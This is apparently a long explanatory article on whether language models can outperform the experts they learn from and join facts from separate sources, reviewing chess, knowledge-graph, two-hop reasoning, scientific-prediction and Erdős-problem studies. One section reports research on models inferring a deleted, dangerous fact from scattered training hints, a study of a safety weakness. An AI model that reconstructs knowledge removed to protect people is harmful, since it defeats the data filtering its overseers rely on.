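Both players and the imitator at temperature 1 find the good move 40% of the time. Near temperature zero, the imitator finds it every time. Neither player could match this by always playing their own favourite move, because each one's favourite is a blunder. Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote among the experts. They also prove that one expert can be enough. If a player usually finds the best move but slips at random, a model that always plays her most common move will beat her, even though it hasn't pooled knowledge from several experts.

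For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This unevenness fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and that they blunder in different ways.

The third network may have failed because the games it was trained on, by players rated up to 1500, varied too little. Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' choices varied in positions that came up often, and found the least variety in these games. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 in the same way. This explanation is plausible but far from settled, since it rests on a comparison of only three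 sets of games.

### When the experts make different mistakes

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classify the chess result as skill denoising, and distinguish it from two other modes, skill selection and skill generalisation. To study each mode separately, they needed facts that could not have been in any model's training data. They took the structure of a graph based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had a language model replace the names with invented ones. The resulting graph had about 25,000 entities, 39 types of relation and 54,500 facts.

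They then simulated experts, each of whom believed a partly false version of the graph. A program wrote paragraphs on behalf of each expert, with sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs and had it complete sentences that were missing the final name.

To test skill denoising, Abreu and colleagues gave each simulated expert the same probability of having each fact right, which they call the coverage level. When an expert had a fact wrong, it had a wrong name of the right kind. With a coverage level of 0.2 and 100 experts, the model completed more than 80% of the sentences correctly at low temperature, but stayed close to the experts' 20% at temperature 1. Low temperature helps because the right name is typically the most common one, even though most of the experts are wrong. On a typical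 fact, about 20 experts agree on the right name, while the other 80 are mostly spread over many wrong ones.

Real experts' mistakes don't always cancel out. If most people who write about a subject share a misconception, the majority vote reproduces it, and lowering the temperature makes the model repeat it more often.

### When each expert writes about what they know

Skill selection can cope with shared misconceptions, provided that people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues state a condition for the case of two experts and a model that imitates their combined text exactly. For a question x, let r₁(x) and r₂(x) be the experts' expected scores, and let g₁(x) and g₂(x) be the shares of the text on x that each of them wrote, so that g₁(x) + g₂(x) = 1. The model can beat both experts only if

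T = average of (r₁(x) − r₂(x)) × (g₁(x) − g₂(x)) > 0.

Whoever is better on a question must, on the whole, also write more about it.

The proof is short. The model's expected score on x is g₁(x)r₁(x) + g₂(x)r₂(x). This exceeds expert 1's score by g₂(x)(r₂(x) − r₁(x)) and expert 2's by g₁(x)(r₁(x) − r₂(x)). To beat both, the model needs both of these quantities to be positive on average, and their sum is T. But a sum can be positive when one of its parts is negative, so the condition is necessary without being sufficient. A little more algebra gives the exact requirement. The model's overall score is

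R(m) = (R₁ + R₂)/2 + T/2,

where R₁ and R₂ are the experts' overall scores. The model therefore beats both experts exactly when T is larger than the gap between R₁ and R₂.

Suppose half the test is law and half is medicine. The lawyer and the doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, and each writes 80% of the text in their own field.

| | Law | Medicine | Overall |
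|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Doctor | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Exact imitator | 78% | 78% | 78% |

The imitator scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% on legal questions, and the same on medical ones. In both fields the experts' scores differ by 0.6 and so do their shares of the text, so T = 0.36. Half of T is 0.18, which is the 18 points by which the imitator outscores each expert. If each expert had written half the text in both fields, T would be zero and the imitator would score 60%, the same as each expert.

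If the lawyer has also studied medicine and gets 85% of those questions right, she averages 87.5%, while the doctor still averages 60%. T falls to 0.195, which is positive but smaller than the gap of 0.275, and the imitator, at 83.5%, no longer beats her. Low temperature would help here too. If each expert always gives the same answer to the same question, a model that always chooses the most likely answer follows the lawyer on law and the doctor on medicine, and beats them both with a score of 90%.

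Abreu and colleagues divided the graph into 5,000 clusters of related facts and gave each simulated expert different areas of strength. Overall, an expert knew only 1% of the facts in one version and 10% in another. A setting called α controlled how closely experts kept to their subjects. At α = 1, an expert never wrote about a cluster in which all her beliefs were false, and at α = 0.8 she wrote down a fifth of her false beliefs about such a cluster. The model's accuracy rose with α, and with enough experts it came close to 100% in both versions.

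A model that learns from sources that each know 1% can get nearly everything right by combining their specialties. This is impressive, and it probably explains much of why current chatbots seem so learned. But some expert could also have answered each question the model gets right.

### When no expert knows the answer

Skill generalisation is tested with questions that never occur in the training text and that no expert can answer. Someone might ask what award the screenwriter of a certain film won, when one expert knows who wrote the film and another knows what that writer won. The pharmacologist and the neurologist were in the same position, but in the film example the answer follows strictly from the two facts, so it is distributed knowledge in the logicians' sense.

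Answering such a question takes two-hop reasoning, which means joining two separately known facts. For this harder task, Abreu and colleagues used a larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion adjustable values. Each simulated expert knew one cluster and made no mistakes. They trained the model on six million paragraphs of single facts, together with up to 80,000 two-hop facts whose halves belonged to the same expert. The two-hop facts taught the model what a joined answer looks like. They then tested it on about 65,000 questions whose halves belonged to different experts.

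| Method | Correct answers across expertise |
|---|---|
| Guessing the commonest answer of the right kind | 20% |
| Single facts and 80,000 joined examples | 34% |
| The same, with single facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate name first | over 60% |

In every case the model answered questions about single facts almost perfectly. So when it got the joined questions wrong, it was failing to combine facts it could already produce one at a time.

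Examples of joining made the most difference to the model when it had to answer directly. Accuracy across expertise rose steadily as the researchers added more of them. Abreu and colleagues explain this with an argument from simplicity. Suppose that training favours the simplest rule that fits the data, and measure a rule by the size of the table it needs. Memorising D joined examples takes D entries. Storing F single facts and looking things up twice takes F entries plus some fixed cost κ for the second look-up. Once

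D > F + κ,

looking up twice is the simpler rule, and it also works for questions that cross from one expert to another. The argument seems to get the direction right but not the size. The 80,000 examples outnumbered the 54,500 single facts, so unless κ is large the general rule should have won outright, and the model still got two thirds of the questions wrong.

There is also a limit on how many examples the experts can supply. If five facts lead to an entity and four lead on from it, they form 5 × 4 = 20 two-hop facts. When one expert knows all nine, all 20 can serve as examples. When one knows the five and another the four, none can. The more finely people divide knowledge between them, the more there is to join, and the less any one of them can show a model about how to join it. (Actual training text is kinder than the experiment in this respect, since it includes review articles and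 textbooks whose authors do connect different specialties.)

Writing out the intermediate name helped most. Abreu and colleagues point out that once the model has written the screenwriter's name, it only has to answer an ordinary question about that person, which one of the experts could have answered. The chain of thought turns a problem of generalisation into two problems of selection. Larger models also often fail when they have to join two facts without writing anything down.

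Even a perfect score would not show that the model could do everything Swanson did. The researchers chose the questions, so the model never had to notice that a film and an award were worth considering together. Choosing which pairs to consider is a large part of the work in the scientific literature, where worthless pairs vastly outnumber valuable ones.

### What imitation does not explain

Abreu and colleagues say that their framework "does not capture the idea of *skill discovery*", which they leave to future work. Skill discovery is the counterpart of a new concept. The experiments could not have produced a new concept, because every correct answer was a name already in the graph and every question used one of the 39 relations. Like the logician's fixed set of basic statements, the graph cannot represent an idea outside its vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues likewise write about chess that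 denoising gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

Transcendence explains only what a model can achieve by imitation. Neither paper claims that machines cannot discover skills, but their frameworks don't cover AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, or much of the training of current language models. After a model has learned to imitate text, developers often reward it for correct answers, and it may then learn things that were in none of its sources.

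### Predicting results before seeing them

Nobody can list all the experts whose writing went into a real language model, let alone test them, so researchers can't apply the definition of transcendence directly. They can instead compare models with specialists on questions whose answers neither has seen.

BrainBench was an early test of this kind. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* had published in 2023. For each one, neuroscientists wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for instance by swapping two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". Humans and models had to pick the real version, so guessing would score 50%. The 171 human experts averaged 63.4%, and 66.2% on the fifth of answers where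 they had rated their expertise highest. The language models averaged 81.4%.

Instead of asking the models for an answer, the researchers measured the perplexity of each version of an abstract and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model gives to each piece of the text, so a higher number means less predictable text. Several checks suggested that the models had not memorised the abstracts. For example, they did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, and a small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers that excluded the test items also beat the human experts.

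The study compared the models with average scores, so it does not establish that the models would beat the best neuroscientist on every topic, or a group of neuroscientists voting. It is also unclear which mode of transcendence was at work. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed between the two versions, so they were also using the background and methods. This shows that they combined information within one abstract, but not that they joined findings from separate literatures.

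Other evidence suggests that the models do something like filtering out noise across thousands of studies. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench, which would be surprising if success depended on following an argument. In Times Higher Education's *AI better at predicting scientific results than humans*, Bradley Love, the senior author of the original study, took the models' success to suggest that "a great deal of science is not truly novel" and conforms to patterns already in the literature. Such a model might mark an unnoticed connection as unlikely because it breaks the usual pattern.

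Comparing a model with a group of people is a stricter test. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4 to simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 469 measured effects. Its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts and remained good for studies that were not yet public when its training data ended, but they systematically exaggerated the size of the effects. GPT-4 is now an old model, but matching a pool of forecasters is roughly what we would expect from a system that has learned what many people know and averaged out their errors.

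Results in machine learning are more mixed. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), leading models did no better than chance at telling which of two research ideas had worked better, unless the researchers adapted them to the task. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave newer models proposed changes to a program and asked them to predict the resulting score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would help or harm 82% of the time, but its predictions explained only about half of the variance in the outcomes. No people made the same predictions, so the study can't show whether the model did better than an expert would.

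*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), the broadest successor to BrainBench, asks 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. The 15 models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but none of the newest ones, got between 14% and 26% right. Human experts got about 20%. These scores are much lower than BrainBench's, but only 40% of the questions were multiple choice, and the rest asked for a number or an explanation. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions and failing all the others would earn roughly 10% to 13%, so neither the models nor the experts scored far above that.

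The experts were clearly better at judging which questions they could answer. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they thought impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they thought most predictable. The models stayed near 20% regardless of how they rated a question. On BrainBench, by contrast, the models were right more often when they were more confident. This may be because Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the difference in perplexity, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state it. A model's probabilities may contain information that its stated confidence leaves out.

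Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models background facts that specialists had picked from earlier papers, which raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Every model could already supply more than 70% of these facts when asked for them one by one. But most models did worse when given only the facts they could not already supply than when given all of them. When models had to write their own background before answering, they were usually less accurate than with no background at all. They had many of the relevant facts but could not reliably pick out the ones that mattered for the question.

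## Can a language model join facts it read in separate places?

Language models can usually join two facts from separate documents if they write out the step in between. They often fail when they have to answer immediately, even if they can state each fact correctly on its own.

Researchers mostly study this with two-hop questions, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" The answer depends on two facts: Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. These facts have the same form as Swanson's A, B and C. Hay is the bridging term that links Russ to Showing, as blood viscosity linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome. For the pharmacologist and the neurologist, the matching question would be "Which disease is caused by high levels of the protein that drug A lowers?"

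As with the questions about films and awards, the person asking has already chosen which facts to join. Answering two-hop questions is therefore only the easier part of what Swanson did. But a model that can't answer them is unlikely to find unnoticed connections without writing anything down.

### What has to happen in one pass

To produce each piece of text, a language model runs its input through all its layers once, from the first to the last, which researchers call a forward pass. A model that answers Russ's question at once has to do all of this in a single pass:

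1. Early layers combine "Russ" with "spouse" and retrieve Hay. The question never mentions Hay, so at this point the name exists only in the activations.
2. Later layers combine Hay with "born" and retrieve Showing.
3. The last layers turn this into a prediction of the next word.

The order matters because activations only move forward through the layers. Earlier research suggests that a network stores a given fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose Russ's marriage is in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace is in layer 10. By the time the network retrieves Hay, it has already passed the layer that stores the birthplace. Written reasoning removes this problem because the written name becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the network can look up the birthplace from the first layer onwards.

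Eden Biran and colleagues found signs of this problem in real models in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). According to the summary in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), the bridging term appeared in early layers and the second look-up took place in later ones. Biran's group also copied activations from a late layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model another chance at the second look-up. In the best case, this corrected 66% of the wrong answers. For those answers, the model had the bridging term and the second fact, but too few layers left to complete the look-up.

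### An experiment with invented couples

Questions about real facts are a poor test of whether a model can join facts, because the model may have read the answer somewhere. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could answer correctly because its training text often mentions her near the words "United States", without working out the year. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first and last items (here, Johansson and the United States) might have appeared together in training. Connections that nobody has noticed offer few such shortcuts, so test scores that include shortcuts overstate how well a model would find those connections.

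Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, dealt with this by inventing the facts. They generated 693 triplets, each naming a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on them.

For 450 of the triplets, the training data contained both single facts and also the two-hop question, answered once with written reasoning and once directly. These demonstrations gave the models a chance to learn how to join facts. For the other 243, the training data contained only the two single facts, in separate documents, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. With 30 wordings of everything, this came to

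450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580

training examples.

All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They did well on the held-out questions when they reasoned in writing, but no better than chance when they didn't. The researchers could also check the probability of each answer for the two open models, which gave the correct city no more probability than a city taken from another question in the test.

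Balesni and colleagues tried two ways of helping. The first was to put the facts in the right order, by training only the early layers of Llama on the marriages and only later layers on the birthplaces. This barely changed the result. Even without it, about half of the facts should have been in the right order by luck, so accuracy should have been around 50% from the start if order had been the only problem.

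They then rewarded the network during training for representing the bridging term in its activations at layer 10 of 32. The network learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. The researchers point out that this rewarded the network only for finding Hay, not for using it to look anything up.

Other conditions gave better results:

| Where the two facts came from | Accuracy without written reasoning |
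|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt among ten other couples | above chance |
| First one invented, second one known from pretraining | about 20% |

The last row comes from 17 small sets of invented facts, for example that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Llama may already have learned in its original training (pretraining) that Martin Odersky created Scala. It got over 99% of the invented facts right and about 65% of the real ones. Perfect joining would therefore have given roughly 65%, and Llama managed a little under a third of that. This is still strong evidence that a network can join two facts in one pass, since no text could have contained the answer. An earlier version of the paper was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*,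 which would now be too strong.

The same-document result is less encouraging than it looks, because when both facts are in one document, the model can learn to associate Russ directly with Showing. Accuracy fell when facts about other couples were placed between the two, and was back at chance with ten couples in between. Balesni and colleagues also note that when two facts share a document, somebody has usually already seen that they are related. The result is therefore weaker evidence that a model could find a connection nobody has noticed.

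### Why it matters where the second fact has appeared

Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one fact from pretraining makes such a difference. They suspected that a network that learns "Russ is married to Hay" represents Hay in a form suited to outputting the name, which may not work as input to another look-up.

A second group, unconnected with the chess experiments, trained small networks from scratch to find out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used 2,000 coded items with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts in all. The network saw every fact on its own. It also saw 273,600 joined examples, built from 38,000 of the facts. The other 2,000 facts never appeared in a joined example. The researchers then tested new combinations:

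| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| also seen in joined examples | also seen in joined examples | perfect after long training | 100% |
| only seen alone | also seen in joined examples | improves late in training | 97% |
| also seen in joined examples | only seen alone | near chance | 97% |
| only seen alone | only seen alone | near chance | 84% |

If the second fact had appeared only on its own in training, the ordinary network could reproduce it but could not use it as the second step of an inference.

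The researchers looked inside the network to see why. By layer 5 of 8, it had formed the bridging term correctly, even when its final answer was wrong. When they inserted the activations for an item from one question into another, the network still reached the right answer. So the first step worked, and the fault had to be in the later layers.

When a network learns the single fact that Hay was born in Showing, its lower layers retrieve Showing and its upper layers only convert it into output. A simple linear formula fitted the upper layers much less well for joined questions than for single facts, where it reproduced almost everything they did. Learning single facts therefore did not require the upper layers to store Hay's birthplace. Only the lower layers could look it up, but in a joined question the name Hay becomes available only after the computation has passed them. This is much the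 same problem that Biran's group had found, with an explanation of how training produces it.

The looped network in the last column runs its input through the same four layers twice. On the second run, the bridging term enters at the bottom layer and reaches the layers that hold the single facts. Looping does some of what written reasoning does, but the network doesn't write out the steps. With real facts from Wikidata in ordinary sentences, accuracy in the hardest case was lower, at 66%, but still far better than chance.

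This could also explain the invented couples. Hay's birthplace had never served as a second step in training, whereas the creator of Scala has presumably done so many times in pretraining text. Nobody has shown that this explanation holds in large models, but *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in small models, using biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models got 97% of single facts right but almost no two-hop questions. When the researchers added examples that joined facts about some of the people, accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people rose to as much as 76%. For everyone else it stayed at 1% or 2%, whichever of nine formats the added examples took. The models seem to have learned to join facts about particular people without learning a general method.

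If large models work like this, they will find some unnoticed connections much more easily than others. If many later papers use the neurologist's finding about B and C as a step in their own arguments, a model trained on those papers may be able to join the finding to the pharmacologist's result, even though no paper does so. If nobody has built on the finding, the model may only be able to quote it. Unfortunately, people are also most likely to have missed these neglected findings.

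### Larger and newer models

The usual measure of this weakness is the compositionality gap, the share of questions for which a model answers correctly about each fact separately but gets the question that combines them wrong. Ofir Press and colleagues described it in GPT-3, and Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) confirmed in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* that newer models have it too. Balesni and colleagues compared 19 models on questions about real people and places and found that writing out the reasoning still helped, though larger models may need it less.

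In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. They built chains of facts from Wikidata and counted a chain only if the model knew every fact in it. The three headline models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, joined two facts correctly 100% of the time when the prompt supplied them, even with invented names and 16 decoy chains. From memory, they joined two facts correctly 37% to 64% of the time. With four facts, none got more than 12% right.

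Models join facts in a prompt more easily than facts from memory, but they can still fail. When Detkov and colleagues gave the same three models a network of 50 to 60 points as a bare list of links, the models could nearly always name a neighbour of a given point, but they could name a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Smaller models struggle with much simpler tasks. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models of up to 8 billion adjustable values, trained on a trillion pieces of text. One test gave them seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. The best models scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of that advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 pieces of background text came with the question. The much larger models in *ImplicitHop* joined two facts in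 a prompt without error, so scale and further training evidently help a great deal, though they have helped less with facts from memory.

Closed models are harder to test because companies don't always let users switch reasoning off. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.2, which does have that option. One task was to decide whether a path connects two points in a network, which can take many hops. With reasoning off, accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems grew. It was almost perfect with reasoning on at any level, although the model wrote more for larger problems.

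Some of these failures occur because the model has too little room to compute before it answers. Brauer and colleagues put filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The filler carries no information, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute. On questions like "What is the last letter of the name of the capital of Haryana?", it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70%. They cite an earlier test by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%.

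Brauer and colleagues also had DeepSeek V3 add two numbers from memory, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When the model got the sum wrong, they could still read both atomic numbers from its activations, but the sum was missing. The model had retrieved both halves and failed to put them together. (Addition is a slightly different problem from a two-hop question, since the network can look up both numbers at the same time.)

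None of these studies tested the newest closed models with reasoning off, and the gap may be smaller in those models. But even the very large open models in *ImplicitHop* got at least a third of their two-fact questions wrong because of it.

### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

Some conclusions depend on thousands of weak hints, and models have done surprisingly well at drawing them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could still learn a dangerous fact that had been deleted from its training text if the remaining documents hinted at it.

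The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One distance narrows the place down to a circle on the globe. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance settles which is right. Only Paris is consistent with all the documents, though none of them names it, much as a group can have distributed knowledge of a fact that no member knows. To prevent easy guesses, the researchers added noise to the distances and used no known city within 2,000 kilometres of the hidden one. They repeated this for five hidden cities in total, with 5,045 training examples for each.

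The models correctly named the city 56% of the time on average when asked afterwards, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. They could also use the result to identify the local food, giving the correct one an average probability of 57% when the wrong options were foods from neighbouring countries.

Treutlein and colleagues also trained models on single coin flips. At 90% confidence, it takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The researchers could tell which of these coins a model had trained on from the probabilities it gave to the answers 70% and 80%, in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4. They trained other models on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and these models could often write down its definition.

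The models probably made the inference mostly during training, rather than by recalling the training examples and reasoning from them when asked. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the city and coin tasks when it had up to 200 of those examples in its prompt.

One plausible reason this works, when joining two facts about Russ and Hay does not, is that training rewards it. A network will predict thousands of distances from City 50337 better if it represents where the city is, and once that representation is close enough to the one for Paris, the network can use everything it has learned about Paris. Linking Russ to Showing doesn't help a network predict the two separate documents about Russ and Hay. If this explanation is right, training is more likely to produce conclusions that many papers each weakly support than connections like Swanson's, which depend on a few specific links.

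The experiment was also artificial, because every document about a city was of the same simple kind, whereas in real training text the hints are mixed with irrelevant material. Performance varied a lot, and the models were poor at combining two functions they had inferred separately. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to be able to join scattered facts in situations that matter for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they compared, so newer models might well do better still.

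Follow-up work by Jan Betley and colleagues, cited in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), extended the idea to a model's own behaviour. They found that models could describe the behaviour that researchers were training them to show. The 2025 paper studies abduction, which means inferring the hypothesis that would best explain some observations, when the hypothesis comes from facts in earlier training data. It uses the same idea to explain why models absorb more from sources that later examples confirm than from sources that those examples contradict. The model may have inferred which sources are reliable. That ability would be useful to anyone combining published findings, since some of them are false.

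### Stored, computed and derivable

A model can contain both halves of a connection without ever having computed the connection. Whether it "knows" the conclusion depends on which of three states the conclusion is in:

| State | What the network contains before anyone asks | What produces the conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | the conclusion itself | a direct question | Russ is married to Hay |
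| Computed when asked | only the parts | a single pass | who created Nadia's favourite programming language |
| Derivable | only the parts | written reasoning, sometimes long | where Russ's spouse was born |

A conclusion's state can differ between models, and a row of dots may be enough to change it. We also can't tell from a correct direct answer whether the model had stored the conclusion or computed it on the spot. Balesni and colleagues could rule out a stored conclusion only because they had invented the facts.

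A network probably does not store most unnoticed connections, because they appear in no text and it could not store every possible combination. In the data that Zhang and colleagues used, each of the 40,000 facts leads to an item with 20 facts of its own, which makes about 800,000 chains of two facts and 16 million chains of three. Training does little to make a network compute these chains unless they help it predict existing text, as the location of City 50337 did. So a researcher who searches a model's activations for an unnoticed connection will usually find nothing unless the input has led the network to compute it.

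The obvious way to get a model to join two facts is to ask a question that requires both, but someone who asks whether drug A helps against disease C already suspects that it might. With 20 facts about each item, there are 400 two-step routes from any starting point, and the question specifies one of them. Without such a question, a model that writes out its reasoning can try the routes one by one, but it still has to identify which of the 400 conclusions are useful.

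## Have language models made discoveries by joining separate fields?

In 2023 the podcast interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why language models had memorised more or less everything that people have written but had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person with that much memorised would notice that two things cause the same symptom and that this points to a cure. Swanson made this kind of discovery with fish oil.

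### Why there might have been none

The economist Tyler Cowen replied at the time that models probably had made such connections, and "we just haven't asked them". He meant this as a quip, but it fits the evidence that networks compute most connections only when a question requires them. However, tens of millions of people were using chatbots by then, and one might expect somebody to have asked the right question by luck. In *Dwarkesh's Question*, a later post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen was less sure and noted that Patel had still heard no good answer.

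Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, blamed the lack of such discoveries on the models themselves in his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*. By his own account, he was an excellent student but a mediocre researcher, because he could answer questions but found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He thinks developers are building machines with the same weakness. He says models do "manifold filling", meaning they fill the gaps between things people already know. In his view, a real breakthrough starts with a question that goes against accepted belief, as when Copernicus proposed that the earth orbits the sun. Wolf expected a model to write an unusually elegant proof before long, but said this would not count as a breakthrough. In mathematics, he said, a breakthrough would have to connect unrelated fields in a way that opens a new area of research.

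But someone can connect findings without questioning them. Swanson contradicted nothing in either of the literatures he connected, and his work can fairly be described as filling a gap between things people already knew. If models were good at filling gaps, they should have been making discoveries like his. Wolf's account therefore explains why models haven't overturned accepted ideas, as Copernicus did, better than it explains why they haven't made discoveries by connecting separate fields.

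Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, looked for something that researchers have and models lack. In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) he suggests two candidates. A model's values normally stay fixed once training ends, so it cannot learn from its own work, and he knows of nobody with a comparable amnesia who produced a major new idea. Models also compute only when someone sends them a prompt. A person's brain stays active during rest and sleep, and sometimes comes up with an idea about something she hasn't thought about for years. Gwern's guess is that the brain keeps combining memories in the background and lets only the interesting results into consciousness. He proposes that developers could have a model do the same:

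1. Draw two items at random from a store of facts, such as a database of text passages.
2. Give both to a generator, a model with instructions to look for a link that is not obvious. It might be an analogy, a problem that both share, or a contradiction between them.
3. Give the result to a critic, a model with instructions to score it from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the ideas that score well to the store and discard the rest.
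5. Start again, with the new ideas now available as material.

The loop combines only two items at a time, because it can combine three over two rounds by storing a useful pair and then pairing it with a third item. Each new idea added to a store of a thousand items makes a thousand new pairs, so the loop doesn't run out of material.

Almost all of these pairs are worthless, which makes the loop expensive. Gwern's rough upper bound, based on the human example, is 20 units of daydreaming for each unit of ordinary work, and he doubts that many users would pay 20 times as much for an occasional insight. The ratio is a guess about what such a system might spend and doesn't estimate how many insights it would produce. If one pair in a million is valuable, as in the invented figures used earlier for the scientific literature, and each pair costs a cent to examine, random sampling costs $10,000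 per valuable pair, plus the cost of separating that pair from the critic's mistakes. Sampling only related items would be cheaper, but Gwern points out that the most far-fetched pairs may be the important ones.

These explanations lead to different expectations. If Cowen was right, models should start making discoveries once people ask enough good questions. If Wolf was right, they should stay close to accepted belief even then. If Gwern was right, a model with fixed values should find it hard to get beyond its first ideas, whatever the question.

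### Solutions that somebody had already published

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, largely because Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems. They were scattered over more than a thousand papers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, began to collect them on a website, where he marked each one as open or solved.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney typed one of the open problems into ChatGPT, which referred him to a paper that already contained the solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven, according to Scientific American. The first posts about this were accurate. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck wrote that GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 by realising that somebody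 had solved it 20 years earlier. Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post, and The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that other researchers at the company withdrew theirs.

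GPT-5 had retrieved conclusions that researchers had already published, and anyone could check its answers by reading the papers it cited. Still, earlier search tools did this kind of retrieval badly. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), which collects examples from several sciences, calls it "deep literature search" and attributes its success to matching underlying concepts rather than the words each discipline uses for them.

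The same confusion soon happened again. On Christmas morning 2025, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced that GPT-5.2 had solved problem 333 on its own. Within hours, somebody pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes this episode and what followed. By 4 January, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, about when certain numbers are divisible by others. A separate program verified the logic, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. Barreto and Price had noticed that the model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. This gives some support to Wolf's picture of an obedient student, though rewording the prompts was enough to get around the limitation.

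In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that, of 700 conjectures from Bloom's site, it had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. By May another DeepMind team's agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems without help, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved since October 2025. Most of that help was literature search, but in many cases models had combined existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician, to produce new or better solutions.

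Those last cases are unnoticed connections. But most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics or graph theory, and the theorems probably do too. Patel could reply that he was asking for connections between fields whose members don't read each other's work.

### Biology, and what the model had already read

In biology the argument has been mainly about what the model knew beforehand. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, uses several copies of a language model to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, somewhat as in Gwern's loop but starting from a scientist's question. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of mobile DNA spread to many different species of bacteria, a problem they had worked on for years. Their answer, which they had not published, was that the DNA makes its own protein shell and takes tails from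 viruses that infect bacteria. Because it can use the tails of many different viruses, it can get into many different hosts. The co-scientist ranked the same hypothesis first within two days.

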